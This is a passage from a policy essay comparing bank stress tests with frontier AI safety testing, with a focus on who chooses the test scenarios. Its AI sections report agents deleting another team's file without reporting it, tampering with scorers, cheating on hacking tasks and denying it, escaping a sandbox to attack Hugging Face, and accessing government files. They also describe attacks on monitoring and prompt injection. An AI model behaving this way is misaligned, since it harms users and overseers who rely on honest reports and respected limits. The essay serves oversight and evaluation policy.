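The banks' total corporate loss rates differed much less, with the highest typically about twice the lowest. Many of the disagreements about single borrowers probably canceled out, because a bank that was pessimistic about one company was often more optimistic about another. A twofold difference is still large, even though some of it reflects differences in the banks' loans. By comparison, the choice between the two transition scenarios changed the banks' total losses by only 30 percent.

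Some firms could not put the Bank's scenario into their models. Few banks had built their own climate models, and many relied on a small number of outside suppliers. General insurers, which cover things like houses and cars, had the same problem, and a large proportion could not match the physical conditions the Bank had prescribed. The insurers that could adjust their suppliers' models typically projected much higher losses. British general insurers projected that their average yearly losses would rise by about 50 percent by the end of the no-additional-action scenario, but Bank staff thought the increase could be as much as four times larger.

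Default probabilities barely moved in the ECB's 2022 test, and the ECB found many of the banks' inputs to the loss formula "fairly insensitive" to the climate shocks, including the share of a loan lost on default. In the scenario with no new climate policies, chronic physical damage lowered output in the affected industries, but the banks' estimates of what they would recover from borrowers who defaulted hardly changed.

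If a bank's model is insensitive, even a severe scenario can produce small losses. In the earlier example of a bank with €10 billion of high-carbon loans, the scenario raised the yearly default probability from 2 to 5 percent, which cost the bank an extra €120 million. If the bank's model captured only a tenth of that rise, the default probability would be 2.3 percent and the extra loss €12 million. Even if the supervisor made the scenario twice as harsh, the extra loss would be only €24 million.

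### How the supervisor checks a bank's answer

Checking is therefore the supervisor's main protection in a constrained bottom-up test. From March to the end of June 2022, the ECB checked whether each submission was complete, followed the rules and gave believable results for the scenario. When it found a problem, it could demand further analysis or evidence.

The ECB's comparisons between similar banks work well for finding one that is unusually optimistic, but they can't reveal a mistake that most banks make. If nearly all of them use models whose results barely change with a carbon price, a bank with such a model looks normal. The supervisor needs its own estimate to notice this. But a supervisor that can produce a reliable estimate for every bank could almost run the test top-down.

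Europe's regular bank stress tests have had the same kind of checks for longer, and the banks have more at stake in them. The results suggest that banks can still get a lot past their supervisors.

### Models that change with the scenario

The EBA ran constrained bottom-up tests in 2014 and 2016. Supervisors compared the banks' projections with their own model's results. The 2016 test had no pass mark, but supervisors used the results when setting each bank's capital requirement, so banks had a reason to want low projected losses.

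*Modeling Your Stress Away* (Niepmann and Stebunovs, 2018) examined whether European banks had adjusted their models to get more favorable stress-test results. Niepmann and Stebunovs are economists at the Federal Reserve, which runs its own models for its tests. They could not see inside the European banks' models, so they used the projected loss rates that the European Banking Authority publishes for each bank by country and type of lending. From these rates, they estimated how strongly each bank's projected losses responded to economic growth, unemployment and inflation, separately for the 2014 and 2016 tests.

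With those estimates, they could apply one year's model to the other year's scenario. Suppose a bank projected losses of €1 billion in 2014. If its 2014 model, applied to the same loans, would have projected €1.3 billion in the 2016 scenario, then the change of scenario added €0.3 billion. If the bank reported €1 billion in 2016, a change in its model must have lowered the projected losses by the same amount.

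Niepmann and Stebunovs found that the banks whose projected losses would have risen most because of the new scenario were also the ones whose model changes reduced losses most. This pattern remained after they controlled for changes in how risky the banks' loans were. In their summary of the study, *How EU banks modelled their stress away* (2018), they estimate that total projected loan losses would have been about 28 percent higher if the banks had kept their 2014 models.

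The average effect was small, at 1.7 percent of the banks' capital. But for the ten banks that gained most, the model changes saved an average of 15 percent of their capital. At that rate, a bank with €20 billion of capital would have avoided €3 billion of projected losses.

Niepmann and Stebunovs tested the innocent explanation that the banks had improved their models. They fed the actual economic figures for 2013 to 2016 into the 2014 and 2016 models and compared the projections with the reserves that banks set aside for bad loans. Overall, the two sets of models were about equally accurate. Models tended to improve at weakly capitalized banks and worsen at strong ones, perhaps because supervisors were watching the weak banks more closely.

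With only 50 observations, errors in the estimates could produce part of the pattern. Both halves of the calculation depend on an estimate of what the 2014 model would have projected in the 2016 scenario. If that estimate is too high for a bank, it overstates both how much the new scenario added and how much the new model removed.

Random errors would not explain how investors reacted, though. In the two days after the EBA published the 2016 results, share prices and the price of insurance against default both rose more for the banks whose model changes had reduced their losses most. If investors had believed these banks' loans were safer, the insurance should have become cheaper. They seem to have expected the banks to be allowed to hold less capital, which is good for shareholders and bad for the banks' lenders.

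### Evidence from German loans

Banks also use their own models outside stress tests to calculate how much capital they need. Under the older standard rules, a company loan of €100 million might count in full, so an 8 percent requirement meant €8 million of capital. International rules later let banks estimate the risk of each loan themselves. If a bank's model gave the same loan a risk weight of 60 percent, only €60 million would count, and the bank would need €4.8 million of capital.

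In 2007, Germany gave banks the option of using their own models instead of the standard rules. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, studied the effects using German central bank records of individual loans. They compared loans to the same company under the standard rules and under a bank's own model, so differences between borrowers could not easily explain the results.

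The banks systematically underreported risk, and those with more to gain underreported it more. Their models predicted default rates 0.5 to 1 percentage point too low. Loans made under the banks' own models required less capital than loans under the standard rules, but defaulted more often. The banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk.

This is stronger evidence than the comparison of the two European tests, because it uses actual loan defaults. It concerns capital rules rather than stress tests, but in both cases a bank has an incentive to produce a lower number, which saves it money and which its supervisor cannot easily verify.

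*Model-Based Capital Regulation* (2025), a later review by the same three researchers, concludes that large banks often exploited their freedom in modeling, and that they had less freedom where supervisors kept more distance from them. The review favors simpler measures such as the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total assets without using a risk model. Such a ratio can't replace a stress test, however, because it treats a loan to a coal mine and a loan to a hospital as equally risky.

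### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

A stress test can fail even when the supervisor both writes the scenario and specifies the model. From 2002 to 2008, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) used such a test to set how much capital Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac needed. OFHEO regulated these two US companies, which buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee them for investors. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) calls the test "a spectacular failure".

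OFHEO had set out the scenario and the model in a public regulation. *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure* (2013), an earlier version of the research, describes the test as "complex and fully disclosed". The companies therefore had little room to adjust the model in their own favor, but they could work out in advance how much capital the test would require. Many supervisors have tried to avoid this problem by keeping parts of their models secret.

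Frame and colleagues examined the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages and found two main faults. The first was that the scenario assumed too small a fall in house prices. Congress had told OFHEO to base the mortgage losses on the worst that any sizable region of the country had suffered. American house prices then fell by roughly a quarter between 2006 and 2012, more than the scenario had assumed.

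The size of the fall in house prices matters a great deal for mortgages, as it did for the flooded homes in the ECB's test. If a loan is 90 percent of a house's price, the lender can still recover all of it after a 10 percent fall, but after a 25 percent fall a default costs the lender a sixth of the loan. The borrower is also more likely to default after the larger fall, because selling the house would no longer repay the loan.

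The second fault was that OFHEO never updated the model while the rule was in force. A model based on old loans becomes less reliable when lenders relax their standards, since new borrowers may look the same on paper but be more likely to default. Publishing the model as a regulation may have contributed to the lack of updates, because an agency usually has to propose any change formally and invite comments on it.

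The government took control of both companies in September 2008, and the Treasury put about $190 billion into them over the following years. They have since paid the Treasury more than that in dividends, so the final cost is debatable. But the test failed in its purpose, which was to make sure they could survive a housing crash on their own capital.

Neither fault required the companies to cheat. The test's writers had less reason than Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac to want a mild result, but they still produced one. Outside authors can also make plain mistakes, as happened with the retracted climate damage function.

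Supervisors may also have motives of their own. Niepmann and Stebunovs cite a 2015 study by Bird and colleagues, which found that the Federal Reserve appeared to bias its published capital projections upward for large banks and downward for poorly capitalized ones. A supervisor might raise projections to maintain confidence in the financial system and lower them to put pressure on a weak bank. Moving a job from the firm to the supervisor removes the firm's bias, but someone still has to check the supervisor's work for bias.

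### Starting from the loss

A reverse stress test divides the work differently. It starts from a stated failure and works back to the scenarios that would produce it. In 2026 the ECB ran such a test on geopolitical risk with 110 banks, each of which had to find a scenario that would lower its capital ratio by at least 3 percentage points. For a bank with €15 billion of capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a fall from 15 to 12 percent means a loss of about €3 billion.

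The ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) bases its 300-basis-point capital loss on past losses. In years when a European Union country's banking sector lost capital during the past 15 to 20 years, the median loss was about 225 to 250 basis points, so a loss of 300 is somewhat worse than a typical bad year. About a fifth of the banks chose a larger loss. The banks could assume that central banks would change interest rates but could not count on new government support.

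Because the supervisor has already set the size of the loss, a bank can no longer cheat in the most obvious way, by writing a mild scenario to report a smaller one. But it can still look safe by reporting that only an extraordinary disaster would cost it that much.

The banks' scenarios varied a lot in severity. Suppose one bank says it would lose 300 basis points if national output fell by 4 percent, while another says output would have to fall by 12 percent. The second bank may have safer loans, or its model may underestimate its losses. The ECB recognized both possibilities and said that underestimated losses would be a cause for concern. A supervisor could find out which is true by giving both banks the same scenario, or by checking whether their models would have predicted their losses in past recessions.

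The banks also started their scenarios from different events, most often military conflicts, broken supply chains, sanctions, political instability, cyberattacks or a loss of confidence in the economy. About a quarter mentioned a conflict in the Middle East, including the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil travels. Others chose an escalation of the war in Ukraine or tensions around Taiwan. The ECB had asked each bank for the scenario most relevant to it, not necessarily the most likely one.

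Most banks traced sensibly how these events would lead to losses, but some results were odd. Some scenarios had little connection to the loans that geopolitical trouble would threaten most. Several banks projected losing a large part of their capital with little strain on their liquidity, their ability to pay what they owe from day to day. In a real crisis, the two problems usually occur together, because depositors and lenders withdraw money from a bank that is making large losses.

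The banks also described how they would limit the damage. More than half said they would cut or suspend dividends, 40 percent would sell loans or other assets, and 22 percent would raise new capital. The ECB found some of these plans too optimistic. A few banks expected to sell loans at ambitious prices or to raise capital while markets were in turmoil, and some had not considered that other banks might try the same thing at the same time.

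### What a firm knows about its own weak points

The variety of answers is the best argument for letting firms write scenarios. A bank knows which customers depend on a single pipeline or port, and a supervisor watching more than a hundred banks probably does not. A common scenario also can't test every weakness. In the 2026 exercise, some banks lost most from falling interest rates, which reduced what they earned on loans, while others described high inflation and rising rates. A supervisor writing a single scenario has to choose one direction for rates, and banks that are vulnerable to the other may do well in the test.

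Using different scenarios also gives some protection against the mistakes that a common scenario can spread. A hundred separate scenarios will contain more errors in total, but they are less likely to all have the same gap.

Another argument for having banks write their own scenarios is that managers learn more from a scenario they have had to think through themselves. That seems plausible, and both the ECB and the Bank of England designed their exercises partly to improve banks' skills. But writing a scenario does not always teach managers more, because a bank could do it as mechanically as most banks handled the ECB's 30-year scenarios.

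But firms have a strong incentive to choose scenarios they can survive, at least when a good result saves them money. The German loans and the European tests both suggest that many banks will use whatever freedom they have. The results also can't be compared, because if one bank loses 2 points of its capital ratio in a war and another loses 3 in a cyberattack, nobody can say which is weaker. The ECB accepted this in 2026 and warned against comparing the exercise with its regular tests.

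Local knowledge and variety matter most when a test is meant to discover risks, and comparability matters most when the result will set a capital requirement. The American system separates these two uses. Only the Federal Reserve's model determines whether a bank has enough capital, and the results of banks' internal tests remain confidential. A bank that reports an alarming scenario in its internal test therefore does not automatically raise its own capital requirement.

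According to Gyntelberg, Passaro and colleagues (2022), the regular EU-wide test was to move toward a "hybrid" approach that combines supervisors' models with the banks' own. How well this works will depend on which calculations the banks keep. A bank can do little harm by calculating something that the supervisor can verify from its accounts, such as how many of its loans have a fixed interest rate. It can do more harm by estimating the likely losses on its loans in a severe recession, because the supervisor can't verify those from the accounts.

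### Outside parties that the firm pays

The incentive problem remains if the tested firm hires an outside evaluator. Credit rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Agencies such as Moody's judge how likely a bond is to be repaid. Investors paid for these ratings until about 1970, when the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds. An issuer could show a new bond to several agencies and hire the one that promised the best rating.

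Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities, and credit rating agencies gave many of these their highest rating. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its highest rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Neither the banks nor the borrowers owned the agencies, but an agency stricter than its competitors risked losing business to them.

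Payment by issuers was only part of the cause. The agencies' models also gave too little weight to a nationwide fall in house prices. OFHEO made much the same mistake, although Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could not take their business to another regulator. It is hard to say how much of the agencies' error came from wanting to please clients and how much from beliefs that nearly everyone in the industry shared.

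Being able to choose the tester probably matters more than who pays. The ECB charges banks a yearly fee for supervising them, but a bank that dislikes its result can't hire a different supervisor. The companies that sell climate models to banks and insurers are in a position closer to that of the rating agencies. Nothing in the Bank of England's results suggests that these companies skewed their estimates to please anyone, but an insurer that thought one company's estimates of flood losses were too high could buy its next model from another.

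## Who chooses the tests of frontier AI models today

AI developers have much more say over their tests than banks have over theirs. As of late 2026, the company that builds a frontier model usually decides which dangers to test for before release. Outsiders choose scenarios too, but they must wait until the model is released unless the developer lets them test it earlier.

The four jobs in a bank stress test also exist in AI testing. The table shows who does each job in the main arrangements, including the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026.

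| Arrangement | Chooses the scenarios | Gives access | Runs the tests | Checks the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own safety framework | Developer | Developer | Developer, sometimes with invited outsiders | Developer |
| UK AI Security Institute | Institute | Developer, voluntarily | Institute | Institute |
| US tests of hacking ability | Government, by unpublished methods | Developer, voluntarily | Government | Government |
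| EU Code of Practice | Developer | Developer | Developer and outside evaluators it appoints | EU AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Developer | Developer | Developer | State government, if it decides to |
| Australia's proposed law | Not settled | Developer, by law | Independent evaluators | Not settled |
| Gray Swan's tracker | Gray Swan | Not needed, since the models are already released | Gray Swan | Gray Swan, which publishes its data |

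Who chooses the test scenarios matters even if everyone reports the results honestly. Suppose a model would fail 10 of 100 reasonable scenarios. An outsider who picked 20 at random would have about a 90 percent chance of including at least one failure. A developer that already knew its model's weak points could pick 20 scenarios the model would pass and report the results truthfully.

### Developers' own frameworks

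After a 2024 AI safety summit in Seoul, twelve developers published safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will look for catastrophic risks and respond to them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded all twelve for the research group SaferAI. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and weighted each one. For every company and criterion, they recorded a score, the passage that supported it and their reasoning.

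Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere's scored lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice of any competitor on every criterion would score 54 percent, so most of the twelve could do much better using existing practices. The other 46 percent is harder to interpret because it covers practices that no developer has fully adopted, and the criteria follow an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, who also worked on the grading. The criteria may therefore include practices that other experts would not expect.

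Two of the weakest areas bear on the choice of scenarios. Most of the companies scored close to zero on commitments to search for unidentified risks. They concentrate on fixed categories, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so they may never write a scenario for a danger outside those categories. All twelve also scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often depend on words like "severe", with no measurable condition. A developer with such a framework can choose the scenario and wait to see the result before deciding whether it is bad.

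Several developers judge risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero on internal audit, so their frameworks do not commit anyone to checking the testers' work.

For these grades, Stelling and colleagues checked only whether the documents contained commitments, not how good the commitments were or whether the company kept them. A developer that tests carefully but writes vaguely would therefore get a low score. The grades are also a year old. Still, they show that an outsider can predict little from the frameworks about which tests a developer will run.

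### Government testers in Britain and the United States

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) resembles a bank supervisor more than any other body that tests AI before release does. It writes and runs its own tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests of unreleased models. Several other national institutes use Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations.

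But AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days, but the interruption showed that AISI depends on the goodwill of a foreign government as well as that of the developers, whereas the ECB's right to test a bank in Frankfurt doesn't depend on the US government.

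The United States has its own voluntary arrangement, which began with an executive order on June 2, 2026 (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Developers can give security agencies early access to their most capable systems for review, but the government gets no authority to approve or block a launch. The administration finished the details of its tests of hacking ability in early August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, the tests are meant to gauge, before a model's public release, what it could do in an attack.

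Very little else is known about the tests. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the official who announced them did not immediately explain the metrics or how the government would report the results. The government then did not publish the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration still declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

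The tested companies probably know more about the tests than the public does, because the White House planned to discuss the tests with them and invited Anthropic to a meeting the day after the announcement. Outsiders can't tell whether the scenarios are severe or whether the developers helped shape them. The testers' independence from politicians is also in some doubt. *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* (Mills, 2026) cites an Associated Press report that staff at the federal testing center had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A developer that fears political pressure has one more reason to refuse a voluntary test.

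### What a British parliamentary committee wants to change

British members of parliament have begun to question the voluntary system. In September the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of the House of Commons invited four large developers to give evidence. Its notice, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), included the question of whether companies should decide for themselves if a model is powerful enough to need independent testing. That decision comes before the choice of scenarios, and a developer that decides its model does not need independent testing avoids it altogether.

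The committee published its conclusions on November 18, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It identified ten gaps in the British system, including that there is no legal power to get access to models, that nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims, and that developers need not produce evidence of safety before release. The committee also pointed out that voluntary cooperation guarantees nothing when AISI and a company reach different conclusions about the same model.

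Requiring developers to show evidence before release does not by itself stop them from choosing the scenarios, and neither does requiring outside verification. A developer could still collect the evidence from scenarios it picked, and the verifier may confirm only that the developer ran them properly. The committee comes closer to addressing who should choose the scenarios when it argues that government, accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts. Somebody has to turn that decision into scenarios and thresholds, and a company that did so alone would be making much of the decision itself.

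A British law would have limited reach, because most leading developers are American or Chinese. The government could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, although a developer might respond by releasing it there later or not at all.

Governments normally take about two months to reply to such a report, so a formal answer would be due in January 2027. The government had earlier seemed cautious. In April the minister Kanishka Narayan, asked about independent safety assessments, said that the UK believed the vast majority of AI systems should be "regulated at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A hospital regulator, for example, would oversee the AI that hospitals use. This approach leaves a gap before release, when a general-purpose model has no particular point of use yet. In September the chair of the Commons science committee wrote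 to Narayan to ask how confident the government was in developers' own pre-release tests (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm to evaluate them, attack them as an adversary would, and document the results. According to Mills, the EU AI Office, which enforces these rules, can run its own evaluations, appoint independent experts, and demand a model's source code and weights. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher.

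Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025. Developers don't have to sign it, but signing is the simplest way to show that they comply. The Code lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk they identify, developers must write suitable scenarios of how the harm could come about. A developer must therefore consider cyberattacks, but it can decide whether the attacker in the scenario is a lone amateur or a team of professionals.

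The Code also requires testing by qualified independent evaluators, unless the developer's model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through the process, or the developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty. This second exception is sensible while there are few good evaluators, but a developer has little reason to want its search to succeed.

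The developer appoints these evaluators, so they have the same reason to be lenient that the credit rating agencies had. The AI Office can guard against this by appointing its own experts, provided it does so often enough for developers to expect it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) lets frontier developers design their own ways of managing risk but makes them disclose the evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law gives developers this freedom because they hold much of the technical expertise, and requires disclosure so that government bodies can verify their claims. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, for a new model, disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing it. A developer can meet the disclosure requirement by reporting that no outside evaluators took part.

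Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as breaking it. This could discourage precise promises, because a company that commits to twenty named scenarios and runs nineteen has clearly broken its commitment, while a breach is harder to show if the company promised only "appropriate" testing. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches, so the wording matters beyond California.

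Australia's proposed AI Standards legislation would go further toward outside testing by requiring frontier developers operating there to allow independent evaluation of their models. Developers would also have to report incidents to the government quickly. The bill had not passed by November 11, 2026, according to Mills. Officials argue that voluntary rules are not enough, citing a case in which an OpenAI agent got into government files linked to an old Medicare data portal. Mills adds that neither Australia nor the EU has specified which evaluation methods would satisfy its rules. An Australian evaluator might gain the right to enter a developer's premises but find that the developer has already prepared the test scenarios.

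### A test that outsiders wrote

The Frontier Hazard Tracker is a rare case in which the developer has no say in the scenarios. Gray Swan's researchers write the tests, run them on new models as they come out, and publish every result. They keep the test items private so that models are not trained on them.

One of the 17 benchmarks measures how often an AI agent cheats on an ordinary task. It covers 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan had tested 20 models on it by early December. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent has to free up storage shared by several teams. One model deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Cheating here also includes tampering with the program that scores the task.

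OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 percent of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, and xAI's Grok 4.7 did in 50.9 percent. All the models faced the same scenarios, so the differences can't come from one developer choosing easier tests than another. In that respect the tracker is better than a comparison of developers' own reports, and it gives a company that wants to use an agent a good reason to avoid the models that cheated most.

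Small differences are much less informative. Faisal gives the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 as 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so it would be rash to rank it firmly above Gemini 4 Neon, whose rate is 8.0 percent. An average can also hide the pattern of failures. With 25 scenarios, a rate of 4 percent could mean that a model always cheats in one scenario and never in the others, or that it cheats occasionally in all of them. A company that never uses agents for the kind of task in that one scenario could ignore the first result but should worry about the second.

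The ranking also depends on what Gray Swan tests. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or document the agent reads. Google would be tempted to pick that benchmark if it could choose. Publishing all 17 benchmarks reduces the problem, but Gray Swan still decides which ones to build. It is now working on 12 more with the chipmaker Nvidia, which also makes AI models.

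The tracker's main limitation as a model for stress tests before release is its timing. Gray Swan tests models already in use, so a bad result can influence buyers and the next version but can't prevent the first harm. The tracker also measures behavior in Gray Swan's own setup, so it doesn't show whether the developer's monitoring would detect the cheating, how many customers have given their agents access to shared files, or whether anyone could restore what an agent deleted. Because the scenarios are written to tempt an agent, a 0.8 percent rate in them can't be used to estimate how often it cheats in an office.

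Gray Swan also has a commercial interest, because it sells private evaluations to AI developers. It pays for the public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy. So far this interest does not appear to have softened the published results, since some very large companies did badly.

Gray Swan also lets the public choose the attacks. Since September 2024, it has held 19 competitions in which participants try to make anonymous models misbehave, and it has paid more than $1 million in prizes. In the November 2026 competition, 0.3 percent of attempts succeeded against the most resistant of 24 models, and 11.4 percent succeeded against the least resistant. Thousands of people will try attacks that a small team would never think of, but they will concentrate on the kinds that win prizes.

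### Whether outsiders find what developers miss

The clearest evidence that outside testers can find what developers miss comes from work on Anthropic's systems. A METR employee attacked Anthropic's monitoring for three weeks and found weaknesses that the company had not known about. AISI ran a hacking exercise under an unusual condition it had chosen, live internet access, and the results led Anthropic to raise its published estimate of the risk from misaligned models. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that AISI also found unauthorized actions by agents built on OpenAI's models. In separate tests, AISI checked five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026) in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

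An outside audit can also show how much of a familiar score comes from cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks with three versions of the instructions and had all 1,518 runs checked for cheating. When the instructions contained no warning, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average, but they had cheated in 37.1 percent of those passes, for instance by searching the internet for a published solution or reading the file that contained the answer. They passed only 26.1 percent of the tasks without cheating.

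Kouremetis contrasts this with Anthropic's report, made without an audit for cheating, that Claude Opus 4.6 passed nearly every task on Cybench, a well-known hacking benchmark. The model may have cheated on some of those tasks. Cheating rates differed a great deal between models, so subtracting 37 percent from Anthropic's figure would not reliably correct it. Undetected cheating would have made the model look more skilled at hacking than it was, which is the safer error in a test of dangerous abilities, but it would also have hidden the model's willingness to break the rules.

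The three sets of instructions are even better evidence that it matters who writes the scenario. The strictest version listed forbidden behavior and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. It lowered the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, although a stricter prompt made some models cheat more. The tasks and models were the same, so a developer that wanted a low rate could cut it by nearly three quarters just by choosing the wording. This would not have to be dishonest, since a careful customer might well include such a warning.

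However, it is not enough for an auditor to come from outside the developer. Kouremetis mentions an earlier audit by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found cheating in 0.3 percent of Cybench records. In Kouremetis's study, cheated passes made up about 15 percent of all runs without a warning. Both auditors were outsiders, though their audits covered different models and perhaps defined cheating differently. Developers also sometimes find their own failures. Anthropic searched its old transcripts and discovered three break-ins by its models.

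These cases therefore support outside testing more firmly than outside choice of scenarios. In most of them the outsiders chose the scenario, ran the test and interpreted the results, so we can't tell which of the three made the difference. To separate them, researchers could give one model to a developer's team and an outside team, let each write 20 scenarios, and have both teams run all 40. If the model failed more often in the outsiders' scenarios no matter who ran them, the choice of scenarios would be responsible. The experiment would cost little compared with training a frontier model.

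### The case for letting developers choose

The best argument for letting developers choose the tests is their expertise. They know how their model works, which tools their agents have and where earlier versions went wrong. Singer and colleagues give this knowledge as the reason California trusts developers to design their own practices. An outsider may write scenarios that could never happen, or miss a weakness that an engineer could easily have pointed out. Banks similarly argue, with some justification, that they know their borrowers better than outsiders do.

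Secrecy is a second concern. An unreleased model is a valuable secret, and each additional person with access could leak it or lose a password. Some tests are themselves dangerous, because a good scenario about a biological weapon may contain information that few people should have. Outside testing also takes money and time. A developer has to set up secure access and answer questions, and a 30-day review is long in an industry that replaces its models within months. This would be a greater burden for a small developer than it is for Google.

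Most of these objections concern who gets access and who runs the test, so they apply less to letting an outsider write the scenarios. The Bank of England did not need to see the seven banks' loan files to write a 30-year path for the carbon price. An AI institute could write a scenario in which monitoring fails for a month during a wave of skilled attacks, and the developer could run it on its own computers without sharing the model's weights. This would add little expense, because the developer has to run some scenarios anyway.

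The need for expertise is harder to dismiss. Someone who doesn't know a developer's tools will write general scenarios, but the most dangerous failures may come from one particular permission or forgotten setting. An outsider could learn these details by working inside the company.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, proposes in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside evaluators have the same access as employees throughout a model's development. External testers have often seen only the final version shortly before release, when the company may already have been using the model internally for months. Testing only the model also doesn't assess the company's monitoring or its response to alarming behavior.

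Apollo cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped from their sealed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data. This happened much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have prevented it, whoever had chosen the scenarios. Apollo is not neutral, since it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator and would gain work from the idea. But its point about timing is right and also applies to government institutes.

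Embedded evaluators work beside the developer's team every day, so they may come to see its problems the way the team does. Research on banks found that large banks had less freedom to skew their models where supervisors kept more distance. An embedded evaluator would need an employer other than the developer, and probably a limited term.

### Sharing the choice

An outside party could also write a core set of scenarios that every developer has to run, and each developer could add scenarios about its own deployment. No government has adopted this design for frontier AI. It would combine two approaches that bank supervisors use separately: a common scenario for comparing banks and each bank's own scenario for finding weaknesses.

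Suppose the core set has 20 scenarios and the developer adds 10. The core set might include a stolen administrator password, a month without monitoring, and a tenfold rise in hostile requests. The developer's additions would depend on its products. For example, a company that sells agents to hospitals might add a scenario in which an update lets the agents change prescriptions as well as read them. Only results on the core set would be comparable between companies, and a developer should not be able to raise its core score by adding easy scenarios of its own.

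The developer could run all 30 scenarios and let an outsider repeat some of them. If the developer had misreported three results and the outsider repeated ten scenarios at random, the outsider would have about a 72 percent chance of picking at least one of the three. The outsider would do only a third of the work, yet the developer could not count on the false results going unnoticed. This works best for large discrepancies, because AI models don't behave identically every time. A failure rate of 4 percent in one run and 6 percent in the next may be chance.

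The outsider should also be able to reject or change the developer's scenarios. Otherwise the developer may make each adverse event harmless, for instance by assuming that engineers notice a monitoring failure within an hour. A simple rule would be for the developer to propose the event and the outsider to set its severity. The engineer who knows about the forgotten setting would then propose it as an event, and someone with no stake in the result would decide how long the setting stays wrong.

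Such a system would need little new infrastructure, because the institutes that already use Inspect could exchange scenarios in a common format and have developers run them. But if all the institutes used one core set, a mistake in it would spread to every test, as the faulty climate damage function did. Two or three groups could each write part of the core set independently. Their scenarios would overlap in places, and where one group left out a danger that another included, they would find the gap before the developers did.

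## Whether the tested party should know the scenarios in advance

If a supervisor publishes its scenarios and models before a test, banks have time to prepare for the risks it cares about. Critics can look for mistakes, and anyone can compare the results because the conditions are known. But a bank that knows how the supervisor will estimate its losses can lower the estimate without becoming any safer.

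Suppose the supervisor's model predicts the same losses on all loans for office buildings. A bank that has read the model can replace its loans on full offices with higher-interest loans on half-empty ones without changing its projected losses. Daniel Tarullo, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned in 2016 that full disclosure would let banks "take risks in areas not well-captured by the stress test".

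AI testers face the same choice, because a developer can prepare for a test it knows about. They also face an added difficulty, because the model itself may recognize that it is being tested even if neither it nor the developer has seen the test before.

### When secrecy helps and when it backfires

*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2020) analyzes the choice with a mathematical model of one bank and one regulator. The bank can buy a safe asset or a risky one. It knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, while the regulator has only an estimate from its own model. The bank always prefers the risky asset, because other people bear part of the damage if the bank runs short of money. The regulator wants the bank to buy the risky asset only if the asset would keep enough of its value in a crisis.

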